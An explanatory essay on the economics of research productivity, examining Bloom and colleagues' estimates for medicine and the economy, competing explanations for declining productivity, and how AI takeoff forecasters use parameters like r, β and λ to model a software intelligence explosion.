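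A count of drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a marginal treatment, and only two or three of each year's approvals become commercial successes. Counts of other kinds of invention can move in the opposite direction. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents 45 years of data on American firms, in which patents per unit of research rose.

### Cancer and heart disease

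Bloom and colleagues therefore put more weight on a measure of what medicine achieves, the years of life that people gain when fewer die of a disease. They calculate it by multiplying three quantities:

years gained per person = share of deaths from the disease × remaining life expectancy × proportional fall in the disease's death rate

If a disease causes a fifth of all deaths among people who can expect to live another 30 years, a 1% fall in its death rate adds 0.2 × 30 × 0.01 = 0.06 years of life per person, or 60 years for every 1,000 people.

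"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the number of scientific publications on each disease to measure research effort, because spending figures by disease were not available over a long enough period. It also uses a second count, limited to publications that reported clinical trials. Both are loose substitutes for spending. The count of all publications rises if scientists divide the same work into more papers, and the count of trials misses the laboratory research on which the trials depend.

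| Disease and period | Research counted | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | −0.6% |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | −6.8% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 16-fold | 23-fold | −10.1% |
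| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | −3.7% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Clinical trials | 24-fold | 25-fold | −7.2% |

In heart disease, the yearly gain in years of life was about the same at the end as at the start, so nearly all of the decline in research productivity reflects growing effort. For all cancers together, the yearly gain almost tripled. Cancer research was nearly as productive in 2006 as in 1975 if effort is measured by publications, but almost 80% less productive if it is measured by trials.

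### Why medicine has no value of β

Bloom and colleagues calculate β from a percentage growth rate, which depends on the starting level. For medicine, several starting levels are reasonable. Suppose a 65-year-old can expect to live to 81, and a new treatment adds a year. That is an improvement of about 1.2% measured against the whole lifespan, or about 6% measured against the 16 years that remained. For the same research record, β would be roughly five times larger using the whole lifespan than using the remaining years.

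American life expectancy has also risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade, with no sign of exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide the absolute gain, in years of life or in drugs approved, by effort. This test is easier to pass than the one they apply to chips and crops, because a field passes if the same effort keeps adding the same number of years, even though the percentage growth rate is slowly falling.

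The medical figures can still be used to learn something about β. When β is 1, constant effort brings constant absolute gains. If the technology level is the total number of years gained so far, and λ is 1, then a fall in years gained per unit of research means that β is above 1 and r is below 1. On that scale, heart disease and breast cancer research are below the feedback threshold on both measures of effort, while research on all cancers is close to it when effort is measured by publications. A different scale could change the result, so the medical cases cannot go in the same table as chips and corn.

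### The rise and fall of cancer research productivity

The productivity of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, both for all cancers together and for breast cancer, and then began to fall. The figure of −0.6% a year for all cancers is an average over the rise and the later decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may become easier to find at first and harder later.

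An idea production function with a fixed β cannot produce this pattern. If the technology level is again the total number of years gained so far, the gain per unit of research keeps rising when β is below 1 and keeps falling when β is above 1. To fit the pattern, β would have to start below 1 and rise above it as the field matures. That could happen if early discoveries first give researchers new tools or show them where to look. The fishing-out effect would then take over once researchers had used up the opportunities those discoveries opened.

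Some of the early rise may come from how the study measures deaths. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues calculate mortality from five-year survival rates, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. If doctors find a tumour two years earlier, the patient survives two years longer after diagnosis even if the date of death does not change. Wider screening can therefore look like better treatment. The heart disease estimates do not have this problem because they use the ordinary death rate among people aged 55 to 64.

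If the rise was real, it shows that extrapolating from a short record in a young field is risky. An analyst in 1985 with ten years of cancer data would have found research becoming more productive each year, and could not have told from those data that the trend was about to reverse.

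## Do the estimates measure how hard ideas are to find, or something else?

Bloom and colleagues measured how fast research effort grew and how fast technology improved, and inferred β from the gap between the two. They did not observe ideas getting harder to find, and something else could have caused the gap. Maxwell Tabarrok, in the blog post *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel every year but accelerates no faster. Drag that grows with speed would explain this, he writes, but it is only a guess, because a leaking fuel line would produce the same readings.

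The cause of the decline matters for AI because some possible causes apply only to human researchers or to markets. If one of these explains part of the decline, β overstates fishing out, and AI researchers not subject to that cause would face milder diminishing returns.

Economy-wide research productivity fell 41-fold from the 1930s while TFP roughly tripled. If β had been 1, which with λ = 1 is exactly the feedback threshold, research productivity would have fallen only threefold. To bring the economy's r up to 1, causes other than ideas getting harder to find would therefore have to account for the remaining factor of about 14.

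### Research spread over more products

In the late 1990s, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and Alwyn Young developed growth models in which rising research effort is spread over a growing number of products. A larger population supports more product lines in these models, so research productivity for the whole economy falls as products multiply, although no single product becomes harder to improve.

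Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies largely to test this idea. Dilution across products can't explain why research productivity fell in corn or in chip density, because each involves only one product. Breeders develop different seeds for different climates, so a defender of the models could count corn as many products. But research per variety would have stayed constant only if the number of varieties had grown about as fast as seed research, which rose 23-fold in 40 years.

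These cases show that dilution is not the whole explanation, but not how much it adds to the economy-wide estimate. If the number of product lines grew by 1% a year, in step with the American population, it roughly doubled over the period. Correcting for that lowers β from the working paper's 3.4 to about 2.7. For β to fall to 1, the number of product lines would have to have grown 14-fold, or 3.6% a year.

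AI companies also divide their researchers among products, such as coding assistants and video generators. But the feedback loop runs through one product, the systems that do AI research, and a company that wanted to speed up the loop could concentrate its effort on them. The economy-wide β would therefore be too high for modeling the loop, though probably not by much for this reason alone.

### More patents without more growth

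*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates how research produces ideas from how ideas produce growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. It counts patents as ideas. The data cover nearly all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Inflation-adjusted research spending roughly tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed about flat.

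Patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, but the ratio fell among publicly traded companies, the group Bloom and colleagues used for their firm data. Fort and colleagues also estimated that a 10% increase in a given firm's research budget was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. The paper compares firms over five-year periods and finds that an extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's stock of patents went with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker in 1977–1982, and an extra 3.7 points in 2012–2017. The growth that firms had in common, regardless of their own patents, did decline. Of the 70 percentage points of sales growth that patenting firms achieved between 1977 and 2017, firms' patents predict 19 and changes in employment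 predict another 26. The contribution of everything else turned negative after 2007, possibly because firms now benefit less from one another's ideas.

This is weaker evidence against fishing out than it first appears. If A is the stock of patents and λ = 1, multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A and dividing by S gives:

new patents per unit of research = θ · A^(1−β)

The right side rises whenever β is below 1, so patents per dollar can rise despite fishing out, as long as it is mild. For example, if the stock of patents had grown fivefold while patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, β would be about 0.75. Research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense would have stayed constant only if the growth rate of the patent stock had tripled along with spending.

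A β of 0.75 would still be striking for takeoff forecasts, because it puts r above 1. But that r would apply to patents, and a patent is not a fixed percentage improvement in anything. Companies may also have started to patent smaller advances. Fort and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose text resembles later patents more than earlier ones, and citations from other firms. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell back.

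One of their own tests also supports fishing out. They asked whether the average firm's patenting declined over time after accounting for its research inputs. It declined clearly in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of those two used the most direct measures available, actual research spending and ordinary patents.

If growth is being lost after ideas are found, the economy-wide β overstates fishing out. Tadepalli's essay in Asterisk, *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, suggests that ideas may instead be getting harder to sell. That obstacle hardly exists within an AI company, which can adopt a more efficient training method without finding a customer for it. But it would remain in the wider economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, therefore questions whether large numbers of AI researchers would be enough to revive productivity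 growth.

### Ideas that displace other ideas

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) compares firms' research spending with the productivity of their factories, using about 670,000 yearly observations of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018. In the earliest period, a firm with twice the research spending had about 0.7% higher total factor productivity the following year. By 2008–2018, the difference was about 1.3%. The results were almost the same when the paper used changes in research tax credits to predict spending, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because productive firms spend more on research.

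The return on an extra dollar of accumulated research also rose, from 8.8% to 23.5% a year, assuming 15% of that research goes out of date annually. Firms normally invest until the return no longer exceeds the cost, so a return this high needs an explanation. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research had both fallen, which should have lowered the return. Ando and colleagues also found no sign that research had become harder to expand quickly or that employers had gained more power over researchers' pay. They concluded by elimination that research must be going out of date faster.

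They then found that firms spent less on research when rivals in the same industry had spent more, and that this association more than doubled in strength over time. From this they inferred that at least 12% of a firm's research became obsolete each year in the earliest period, and at least 32% in the latest. They give the example of VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, which lost its lead soon after a rival, Lotus, released a better design in 1983.

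Faster obsolescence shrinks the stock of useful research that a given budget can support. When spending grows at a rate g and a share δ of the stock goes out of date each year, the stock settles at:

research stock = annual spending / (g + δ)

With g at 4%, a firm accumulates about six years' worth of spending if it loses 12% of its stock a year, but less than three if it loses 32%. While the stock adjusts, it grows more slowly than spending, and Ando and colleagues conclude in the July 2025 version that this slower accumulation holds back productivity. Dividing growth by current spending would then overstate β by a factor of about two over the whole adjustment.

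This explanation doesn't fit the numbers perfectly. Calculated with each period's own obsolescence rate, the return rises from about 7.5% to about 50%, an increase of more than 40 percentage points, while obsolescence rose by only 19. Higher returns could also reflect market power, because the study measures productivity from revenue, which rises when a firm can charge more.

A product can also become commercially obsolete without any loss of knowledge. VisiCalc's owners lost their market, but users got a better spreadsheet, which could build on VisiCalc. An idea that replaces another still raises A by the difference between them.

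Ando and colleagues also ask why managers have not complained and cut research budgets if research productivity were falling by 8% to 10% a year. A plausible reply is that growing markets have made each percentage improvement more valuable, as happened with chips.

AI companies make one another's products obsolete, but an efficient algorithm still saves as much compute as before after a competitor finds a better one. The industry loses only the effort that companies duplicate by working on the same problem, and that duplication belongs in λ rather than β.

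### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) proposed in 2009 that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. He found that as knowledge accumulated, inventors were older at their first invention and worked in larger teams. Because each researcher masters a narrower area, more of them are needed to cover the same problem. Fort and colleagues note that his paper did not empirically connect these trends to aggregate output.

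In a made-up example, researchers retire at 65 and begin contributing at 33 instead of 25, so their working lives shrink from 40 years to 32. An invention that once took two people now takes four, which halves output per person. Together these changes cut research productivity 2.5-fold, a large loss but far less than 14-fold.

The burden of knowledge is difficult to separate statistically from fishing out, because both grow with the level of technology and so β includes both. But they have different consequences for AI. A company has to train a model on the existing literature only once, and every copy then starts with the same knowledge. The copies don't retire, and one model can combine specialities that would otherwise require a team of people. More knowledge might require a larger and more expensive model, and many copies would still have to coordinate their work, but each new researcher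 would no longer have to learn the field from scratch. An estimate of β from human research is therefore too high for AI researchers to the extent that it includes this burden.

### Defensive research and weaker institutions

Companies may hire some researchers to keep them away from competitors rather than to improve anything. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti model large companies that hire partly for this reason in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*. In their model, when the supply of researchers can't expand easily, this hiring raises wages and makes it more expensive for a new company to enter the market. Research spending then rises while productivity growth falls.

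They find that the supply of researchers in the United States responds weakly to pay. In sectors where established firms spend more on research, those firms survive longer, fewer newcomers displace them, and productivity grows more slowly. *Defensive Hiring*, another version of the paper, applies the argument to American growth from 1929 to 2020. The model adds to the fishing-out explanation more than it competes with it, since all the model's effects get stronger when ideas are harder to find.

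Akcigit, in an article for the IMF (2024), reports that the share of Americans involved in producing patents nearly doubled over two decades while productivity growth halved. He attributes this to small businesses innovating more for their size, and to firms that come to dominate a market turning to protecting their position. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded to a related report in *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024). It objected that the report's model assumes that market power is a root cause of the decline.

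Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Fort and colleagues find that firms with more than 10,000 workers produced 58% of patents in the late 1970s and about 48% in the 2010s, which doesn't suggest that large firms gained control over innovation. But these firms' share of breakthrough patents dipped and then recovered to about 70%. In Ando and colleagues' data, extra research was associated with larger productivity gains at market leaders than at other firms, and with almost no gains at firms with fewer than 100 employees. They also find that scientists' and engineers' wages fell by about 5% relative to other occupations between 1988 and 2018. Those relative wages would probably have risen if defensive hiring had become much more common.

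Defensive research biases β only if its share of all research changes. If a tenth of researchers always do nothing useful, useful effort still grows at the measured rate. If the share instead rose from zero in the 1930s to half by the end of the period, useful effort would have risen about 12-fold rather than 23-fold, and β would fall from 3.4 to about 2.8. For β to fall to 1, more than nine-tenths of today's research would have to be useless.

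The same calculation applies if institutions have become less productive, for instance because scientists spend more of their time on grant applications. In *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, Tabarrok questions whether the cause of the decline lies in ideas at all. AI systems doing research wouldn't need grants or tenure, but they would still work for companies with products to defend, and those companies could use scarce compute to defend them, much as they now use scarce researchers.

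Research productivity has also fallen in Germany and China, which a purely American cause would have trouble explaining. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated Bloom and colleagues' analysis with three decades of data on individual firms in both countries. Their 2023 essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, puts the average decline at 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% a year in China. At those rates, research productivity halves in about 13 years in Germany and about three in China.

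The German result makes explanations based on American patent law or competition policy less convincing, although companies in both countries could have developed similar problems. The Chinese result is harder to attribute to ideas becoming more difficult to find. A halving every three years amounts to a hundredfold decline in two decades, yet researchers in China and Germany can draw on much the same knowledge. Most of the difference probably comes from how quickly Chinese firms expanded their research and from slower growth as they caught up with foreign technology. Some of the spending may also have produced little real innovation. Fort and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese firms that did research and obtained patents gained more productivity than firms that did research without obtaining patents.

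Because β also depends on how fast the firms' output grew, these annual declines are not values of β. The replications confirm that research productivity has fallen outside the United States, but they don't establish how much of the fall is due to fishing out.

### Mismeasured research and growth

Counting researchers is misleading if the average researcher has changed. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), as summarised by Fort and colleagues, attribute falling research productivity to people less suited to research moving into it from production. In their model, the decline stops once the share of people in research stops growing. Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment corrects for some of this, and any remaining error makes the estimate of β too high. A larger AI workforce would not have this problem, because copies of an AI model don't differ in talent.

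Other economists argue that researchers and research equipment are complements, so adding researchers achieves little without more equipment. This would also make β too high as a measure of fishing out, but the equipment bottleneck could be at least as serious for AI, because a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to share the compute for their experiments.

The long delays and loss of old knowledge that Alston and Pardey point to in agriculture can also push β up. Software has shorter delays and no pests to make old knowledge obsolete, so a β estimated from farming probably needs more correction for these effects than one estimated from software.

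Errors in measuring output can matter just as much. TFP statistics may miss improvements in quality, such as a phone that replaces a camera and a map. If true TFP growth had been one percentage point higher than recorded every year, β would fall from 3.4 to about 1.9, mostly because the same rise in research effort would have produced more progress. For β to fall to 1, the statistics would have to have missed about three percentage points of growth every year since the 1930s, twice the growth they recorded.

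Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection by questioning why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for research. Ideas are getting harder to find by that benchmark, but there may be no good reason to apply it to corn or medicine, where people benefit from the absolute number of bushels or years of life. For AI software that does its own research, proportional growth is the natural measure, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce.

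The corrections also multiply. In the examples above, more product lines reduced the economy's research productivity by a factor of 2, longer training and larger teams by 2.5, and defensive research by 2. If all three were right and independent, they would account for a tenfold decline, and fishing out would explain the remaining fourfold decline. β would then be about 1.3 and r about 0.8, close to the feedback threshold instead of far below it. None of these factors is an estimate, and the true ones could be much smaller. But a forecaster who uses r = 0.32 for AI researchers is assuming either that the factors are all close to 1 or that AI research will suffer from the same problems.

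## How have forecasters of AI takeoff used these numbers?

Forecasters of AI software progress have borrowed from Bloom and colleagues in several ways, rather than simply putting the American economy's r of 0.32 into their models. All of them use the idea production function. One used the chip industry's research spending as data, and several compared software's r with that of another field. Some needed a value for λ, the parameter for duplicated work. An error in the estimates for crops or for the whole economy would therefore undermine only some of these forecasts.

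### An early takeoff model

Davidson (2023) built one of the first detailed takeoff models in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

Progress in the model depends on a quantity called effective compute:

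effective compute in the largest training run = software × compute per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute. Davidson guessed that full automation would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. He used the idea production function to model both how research spending improves software and how it makes compute cheaper. As AI takes over research tasks, it adds to the research effort in both areas.

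Davidson first tried a simple version in which only people did research. Effective compute grew about tenfold every two years, so the transition took eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthened it to about 12 years, and letting AI do part of the research shortened it to five. He then ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, which gave a median of three years.

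### Chip spending and the returns to hardware

For hardware, Davidson took research spending from Bloom and colleagues' chip data. But he replaced their measure of progress, transistors per chip, with computation per dollar, which matters more to a company planning a training run.

This gave an r of 6.7 for 1970–2018. If research effort doubles every ten years, as it roughly did for chips, an r of 6.7 means compute per dollar doubles about every 18 months. But r fell from 7.1 for 1970–2008 to 4.3 for 2008–2018. At 4.3, the same growth in research effort doubles compute per dollar only every 28 months. For graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI systems, Davidson estimated an r of 5.2 for 2006–2022.

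The change of measure makes r look too high, because compute also gets cheaper when factories grow or competition reduces profit margins, and the new measure counts those savings as research progress.

An equation with a fixed β also fits the decline after 2008 poorly. With λ = 1, β would have to rise from 0.14 to 0.23 to fit both periods. Davidson started the hardware value at 5.2 and made it fall as chips approached physical limits.

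### Halving the software estimate

Davidson had no comparable record for software, so he fitted the same equation to much sparser data. The resulting value of r is very sensitive to the measured growth of research effort. He put software's recent pace at roughly one doubling a year. At that pace, r is 2.5 if research effort doubles every two and a half years, but 1.25 if it doubles every 15 months.

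The evidence suggested a value of about 2.5. Davidson used half that, 1.25, to be conservative about progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, preferred 2.5 because it fit the evidence better, and he invited readers to judge whether Davidson's reasons for halving it were convincing. With 2.5 and two other changes, the model produced runaway growth in mid-2028. One of those changes cut the computation needed to train human-level AI by a factor of more than a million, so the early date is weak evidence about the effect of software returns alone.

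Both values are above the feedback threshold, but they imply very different speeds. Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, λ is 0.7, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The tenth doubling then takes five months if r = 1.25 and less than four weeks if r = 2.5.

### The penalty for parallel research

The λ of 0.7 in that example is roughly the value Davidson used, under the name "parallelization penalty". Bloom and colleagues tried a similar value, 3/4, as an alternative to λ = 1, but they had not measured λ either. Epoch AI tried to measure it, but its estimate was very uncertain.

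In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden set the penalty at 0.6. They say they know of no good evidence about its value and refer readers to the discussion of the penalty in Davidson's earlier model.

When forecasters estimate r directly, λ affects how fast software improves but not which side of the threshold a forecast is on. Davidson expected that AI matching human professionals would multiply software research effort more than tenfold. If software starts out doubling once a year, a tenfold increase in effort shortens the doubling time to about five weeks with λ = 1, ten weeks with λ = 0.7 and three months with λ = 0.6.

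### Epoch AI's comparison with the economy

Epoch AI used the economy-wide figure only as a contrast. Its best-measured program, the chess engine Stockfish, had an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is more than three standard errors above both estimates for the economy, 0.32 and 0.25, but only about one below the threshold of 1. The chess data are therefore precise enough to distinguish this kind of software from the economy as a whole, but not to determine whether its r is above or below 1.

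For the other programs, Epoch AI began with a vague prior, so the low economy-wide figure did not pull those estimates down.

Epoch AI took the higher returns in software as support for its earlier argument that economic growth would probably accelerate if AI automated research while the compute running it also expanded. In the simple model with capital, growth accelerates only if α, the direct contribution of extra machines to output, exceeds a threshold, which is 0.75 when r is 0.25 but 0.17 when r is 0.83. Epoch AI did not consider the evidence strong for the case where software improves itself on fixed hardware.

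### Forethought's two estimates for software

Davidson also co-wrote Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with Daniel Eth. They started from estimates for particular kinds of software, giving most weight to Epoch AI's central value of 1.4 for computer vision.

They also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm had become about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by around 7% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Bloom and colleagues used the same method for chips and crops, but this estimate relies on a much cruder measure of research effort.

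Eth and Davidson then allowed for two kinds of progress that such estimates mostly leave out. Developers can improve a model after its main training, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples, and better software can give AI new abilities as well as making old ones cheaper. Each might double r. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 for the case where compute stops growing.

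Eth and Davidson use evidence from other fields partly to support their equation. They note that Bloom and colleagues applied this kind of growth model to many technologies. They also cite experience curves, which engineers have found in industries from shipbuilding to solar panels. On these curves, costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the curves relate costs to production rather than research, and that a wrong equation could overturn their analysis.

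Forecasters also use these numbers as a benchmark. An r for software of several doublings per doubling of research might sound incredible, so Eth and Davidson compare it with Davidson's figures for hardware, about 7 historically and 5 for GPUs, though they add that both may be somewhat too high. The comparison shows that such returns are possible, but hardware has by far the highest r in Bloom and colleagues' study. The same software estimate would look extraordinary next to the figures for wheat or the economy as a whole.

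Davidson and Houlden replaced the range with an explicit chain of adjustments.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | Epoch AI's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities | More efficient training also allows a more capable model on the same chips | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training | Fine-tuning, prompting and added software tools | 4 |
| Less compute for experiments | In the past, researchers could run more experiments each year | 3 |
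| Fixed scale of hardware | Larger machines used to open up new, easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Worsening returns by 2030 | Returns diminish more steeply in most other fields | 1.2 |

The final value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, is the one that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite for AI software.

Only the last step draws on Bloom and colleagues, whom Davidson and Houlden cite along with a study of experience curves. They reasoned that software may come to resemble the average field as it matures. They guessed that software could improve tenfold ten more times before reaching its limits, and assumed that r would fall linearly to zero over that range, rather than using other fields to estimate the decline. On this assumption, r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, or by about 0.5 over the three they expected by 2030.

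Basing the size of the adjustment on the other fields would have required choosing among them. The geometric mean of 1.7 and the economy's 0.32 is 0.74, which is below the threshold, while using the 5 for chips instead gives 2.9.

The model's median settings imply a β of 0.25, which is not directly comparable to the 0.2 for chips because the chip estimate assumes λ = 1. Davidson and Houlden use λ = 0.6 and attribute half of software progress to thinking and half to compute for experiments. The numerator of r is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and r is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2.

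These settings also make any acceleration gradual. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. Under the simpler formula in Eth and Davidson's paper, which ignores duplicated work, it would take 11% less. Because r keeps falling as software approaches its limits, progress stops accelerating after about a sixth of the remaining doublings. Davidson and Houlden still estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Much of that progress would come from a large initial jump in speed when AI first takes over the research.

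### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times the present research effort. Their r of 0.31, with λ = 3/4, is almost exactly Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. Because of duplicated work, progressing ten times as fast takes about 22 times the effort at the start (10^(4/3)). Suppose a century of progress means 100 years of 1% growth, which makes technology 2.7 times as advanced. As ideas get harder to find (fishing out), keeping up the same pace multiplies the effort needed by about another 24 (2.7^(1/r)). Together, the two factors multiply the effort by a little over 500.

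Here the requirement depends on λ as well as r. It is about 240 with λ = 1 and the same r, and more than 1,100 with λ = 3/4 and Epoch AI's lower r of 0.25. The figure of 600 is therefore best read as "several hundred".

This is the most direct and natural use of the economy-wide estimate, because the question concerns technology in general, which total factor productivity is meant to measure. The forecast also doesn't require r to exceed 1. It depends on a very large supply of AI researchers, but that supply doesn't have to come from the general technology they produce.

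### The models of 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues as evidence that progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drugs has required more and more research. It lists these diminishing returns as one of four frictions that could slow AI progress, along with limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time.

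Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a different source, an analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025) of three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

They also write that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. Citing Bloom and colleagues, they say the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. But Bloom and colleagues' main economy-wide series rose only 23-fold over about as long. At its average growth rate of 4.3% a year, a 100-fold increase would take more than a century.

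Ord uses the equation, with both λ and β, to study which kinds of explosive growth are possible in principle. He questions the other models' assumption that the growth rate depends on a power of A. Under that assumption, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of A, progress eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. The economists' data can't show which form is correct, because none of the fields they studied produced its own researchers.

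Ord also points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no change in how intelligent each system is. He treats this model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli addresses part of that gap by separating progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute supplies on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. In this model, a lasting acceleration on fixed compute requires both to improve fast enough.

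Tadepalli cites Bloom and colleagues for the idea behind β but does not need their values, or any separate value of β. The steady-growth formula for r is enough. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and takes the growth of research from staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown almost 2.4-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, the calculation is:

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

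If λ = 1, this implies a β of about 0.93, between the 0.2 for chips and the 3.1 for the economy. The method is close to Bloom and colleagues' method, but all the numbers come from the field of AI.

The capability condition relies on an economic parameter from outside their study, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in an Epoch AI model of automation, and notes that growth models of this kind rely on economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. With an elasticity of 0.61, the returns for capability are 3.45. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the same formula would give about 1.35.

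Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether they hold, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. Better estimates of β for other fields would not reduce this uncertainty, because the model doesn't use them.

### Which forecasts depend on the economists' data

| Forecast | What it takes from the economists besides the equation | Value of r for AI software and its basis |
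|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Spending on chip research | 1.25, half the value suggested by thin software data |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | The economy's r, for contrast | 0.83 for chess, from the program's records |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Hardware's r, as a benchmark | 0.5 to 2, from AI and other algorithms, with adjustments |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Steeper returns elsewhere, as a reason to lower r | 1.2, from computer vision, with adjustments |
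| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | The economy's r, as the central input | Not needed for the 600-fold figure |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Evidence that returns diminish | 1.2 to 1.9, from three subfields of AI |
| Ord, 2026 | No values | None |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | The concept of β | 1.07, from recent growth in efficiency and staff |

Suppose the economy's true r is 0.8 instead of 0.31, because market conditions or mismeasurement explain much of the decline in research productivity. On the rough calculation above, the research needed for a century of progress in a decade would fall from a little over 500 times today's effort to about 75 times. Davidson's hardware estimate would not change, because it depends only on the chip data. Tadepalli's 1.07 and the range Chan and colleagues use would not change either.

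Davidson and Houlden would have less reason for their last adjustment, from 1.7 to 1.2. Their range, which extends a factor of three in either direction from 1.2, implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. The same range around 1.7 would imply a 74% chance.

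## What must hold for these estimates to apply to AI software?

A forecaster who applies an r estimated for chips or the whole economy to AI software assumes that the two cases match in what counts as output, what goes into research and how fast research effort grows. A mismatch in any of these multiplies r by some factor. The feedback threshold doesn't change, so a factor of two or three can decide whether a forecast shows software progress speeding up or slowing down.

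### The unit of output

Measuring a harvest in tonnes instead of bushels doesn't change r, because it multiplies every yield by the same constant and leaves growth rates as they were. Many other choices of unit do change it, as in the example of a firm whose sales rise with the cube of its productivity. If B = A^k, then B always grows k times as fast as A, and the idea production function gives:

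growth rate of B = k · θ · A^(−β) · S^λ = (k · θ) · B^(−β/k) · S^λ

B therefore has its own idea production function, with the same λ but with β/k in place of β, so its r is k times A's.

For example, counting all the transistors on a chip gives an r of 5. On a chip of fixed size, the number of transistors along one edge is the square root of the total, so it doubles every four years, while the total doubles every two. Measuring progress by the number along the edge means k = 1/2, which gives a β of 0.4 and an r of 2.5 for the same research.

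The chip industry's TFP gives a similar result. It grew by about 15% a year while density grew by 35%, so k is about 0.43. The broad count of chip research gives an r of 4.6 for density, and multiplying this by k predicts an r of about 2.0 for TFP. The measured value is about 2.5, partly because that comparison uses different years and a five-year lag. Davidson used computation per dollar instead, which raised r to 6.7.

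Bloom and colleagues used transistor counts because they are the original and most famous form of Moore's law, and mentioned performance per watt and the cost of information technology as alternatives. The choice hardly mattered for their question. If one measure grows k times as fast as another every year, research productivity calculated from it is k times as high every year but falls by the same percentage. In their 2018 talk, Bloom and colleagues called their results "highly robust" to the choice of output measure. That is true of the decline in research productivity, but not of β or r.

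The economy-wide estimate also depends on the unit used to measure productivity. Many growth models, including one in the working paper, replace TFP with a term A that multiplies labour alone. If capital contributes a third of output, doubling A raises TFP by only two-thirds of a doubling, so k is 1.5 and r rises from 0.32 to 0.48. For r to reach 1, k would have to be about 3.1.

The choice of units probably doesn't explain the whole gap in r between chips and the economy. For chips to match the economy's r of 0.32, transistor density would have to double about 16 times for each doubling of a better measure of progress. The roughly 21 doublings of density since 1971 would then amount to only about a 2.5-fold improvement.

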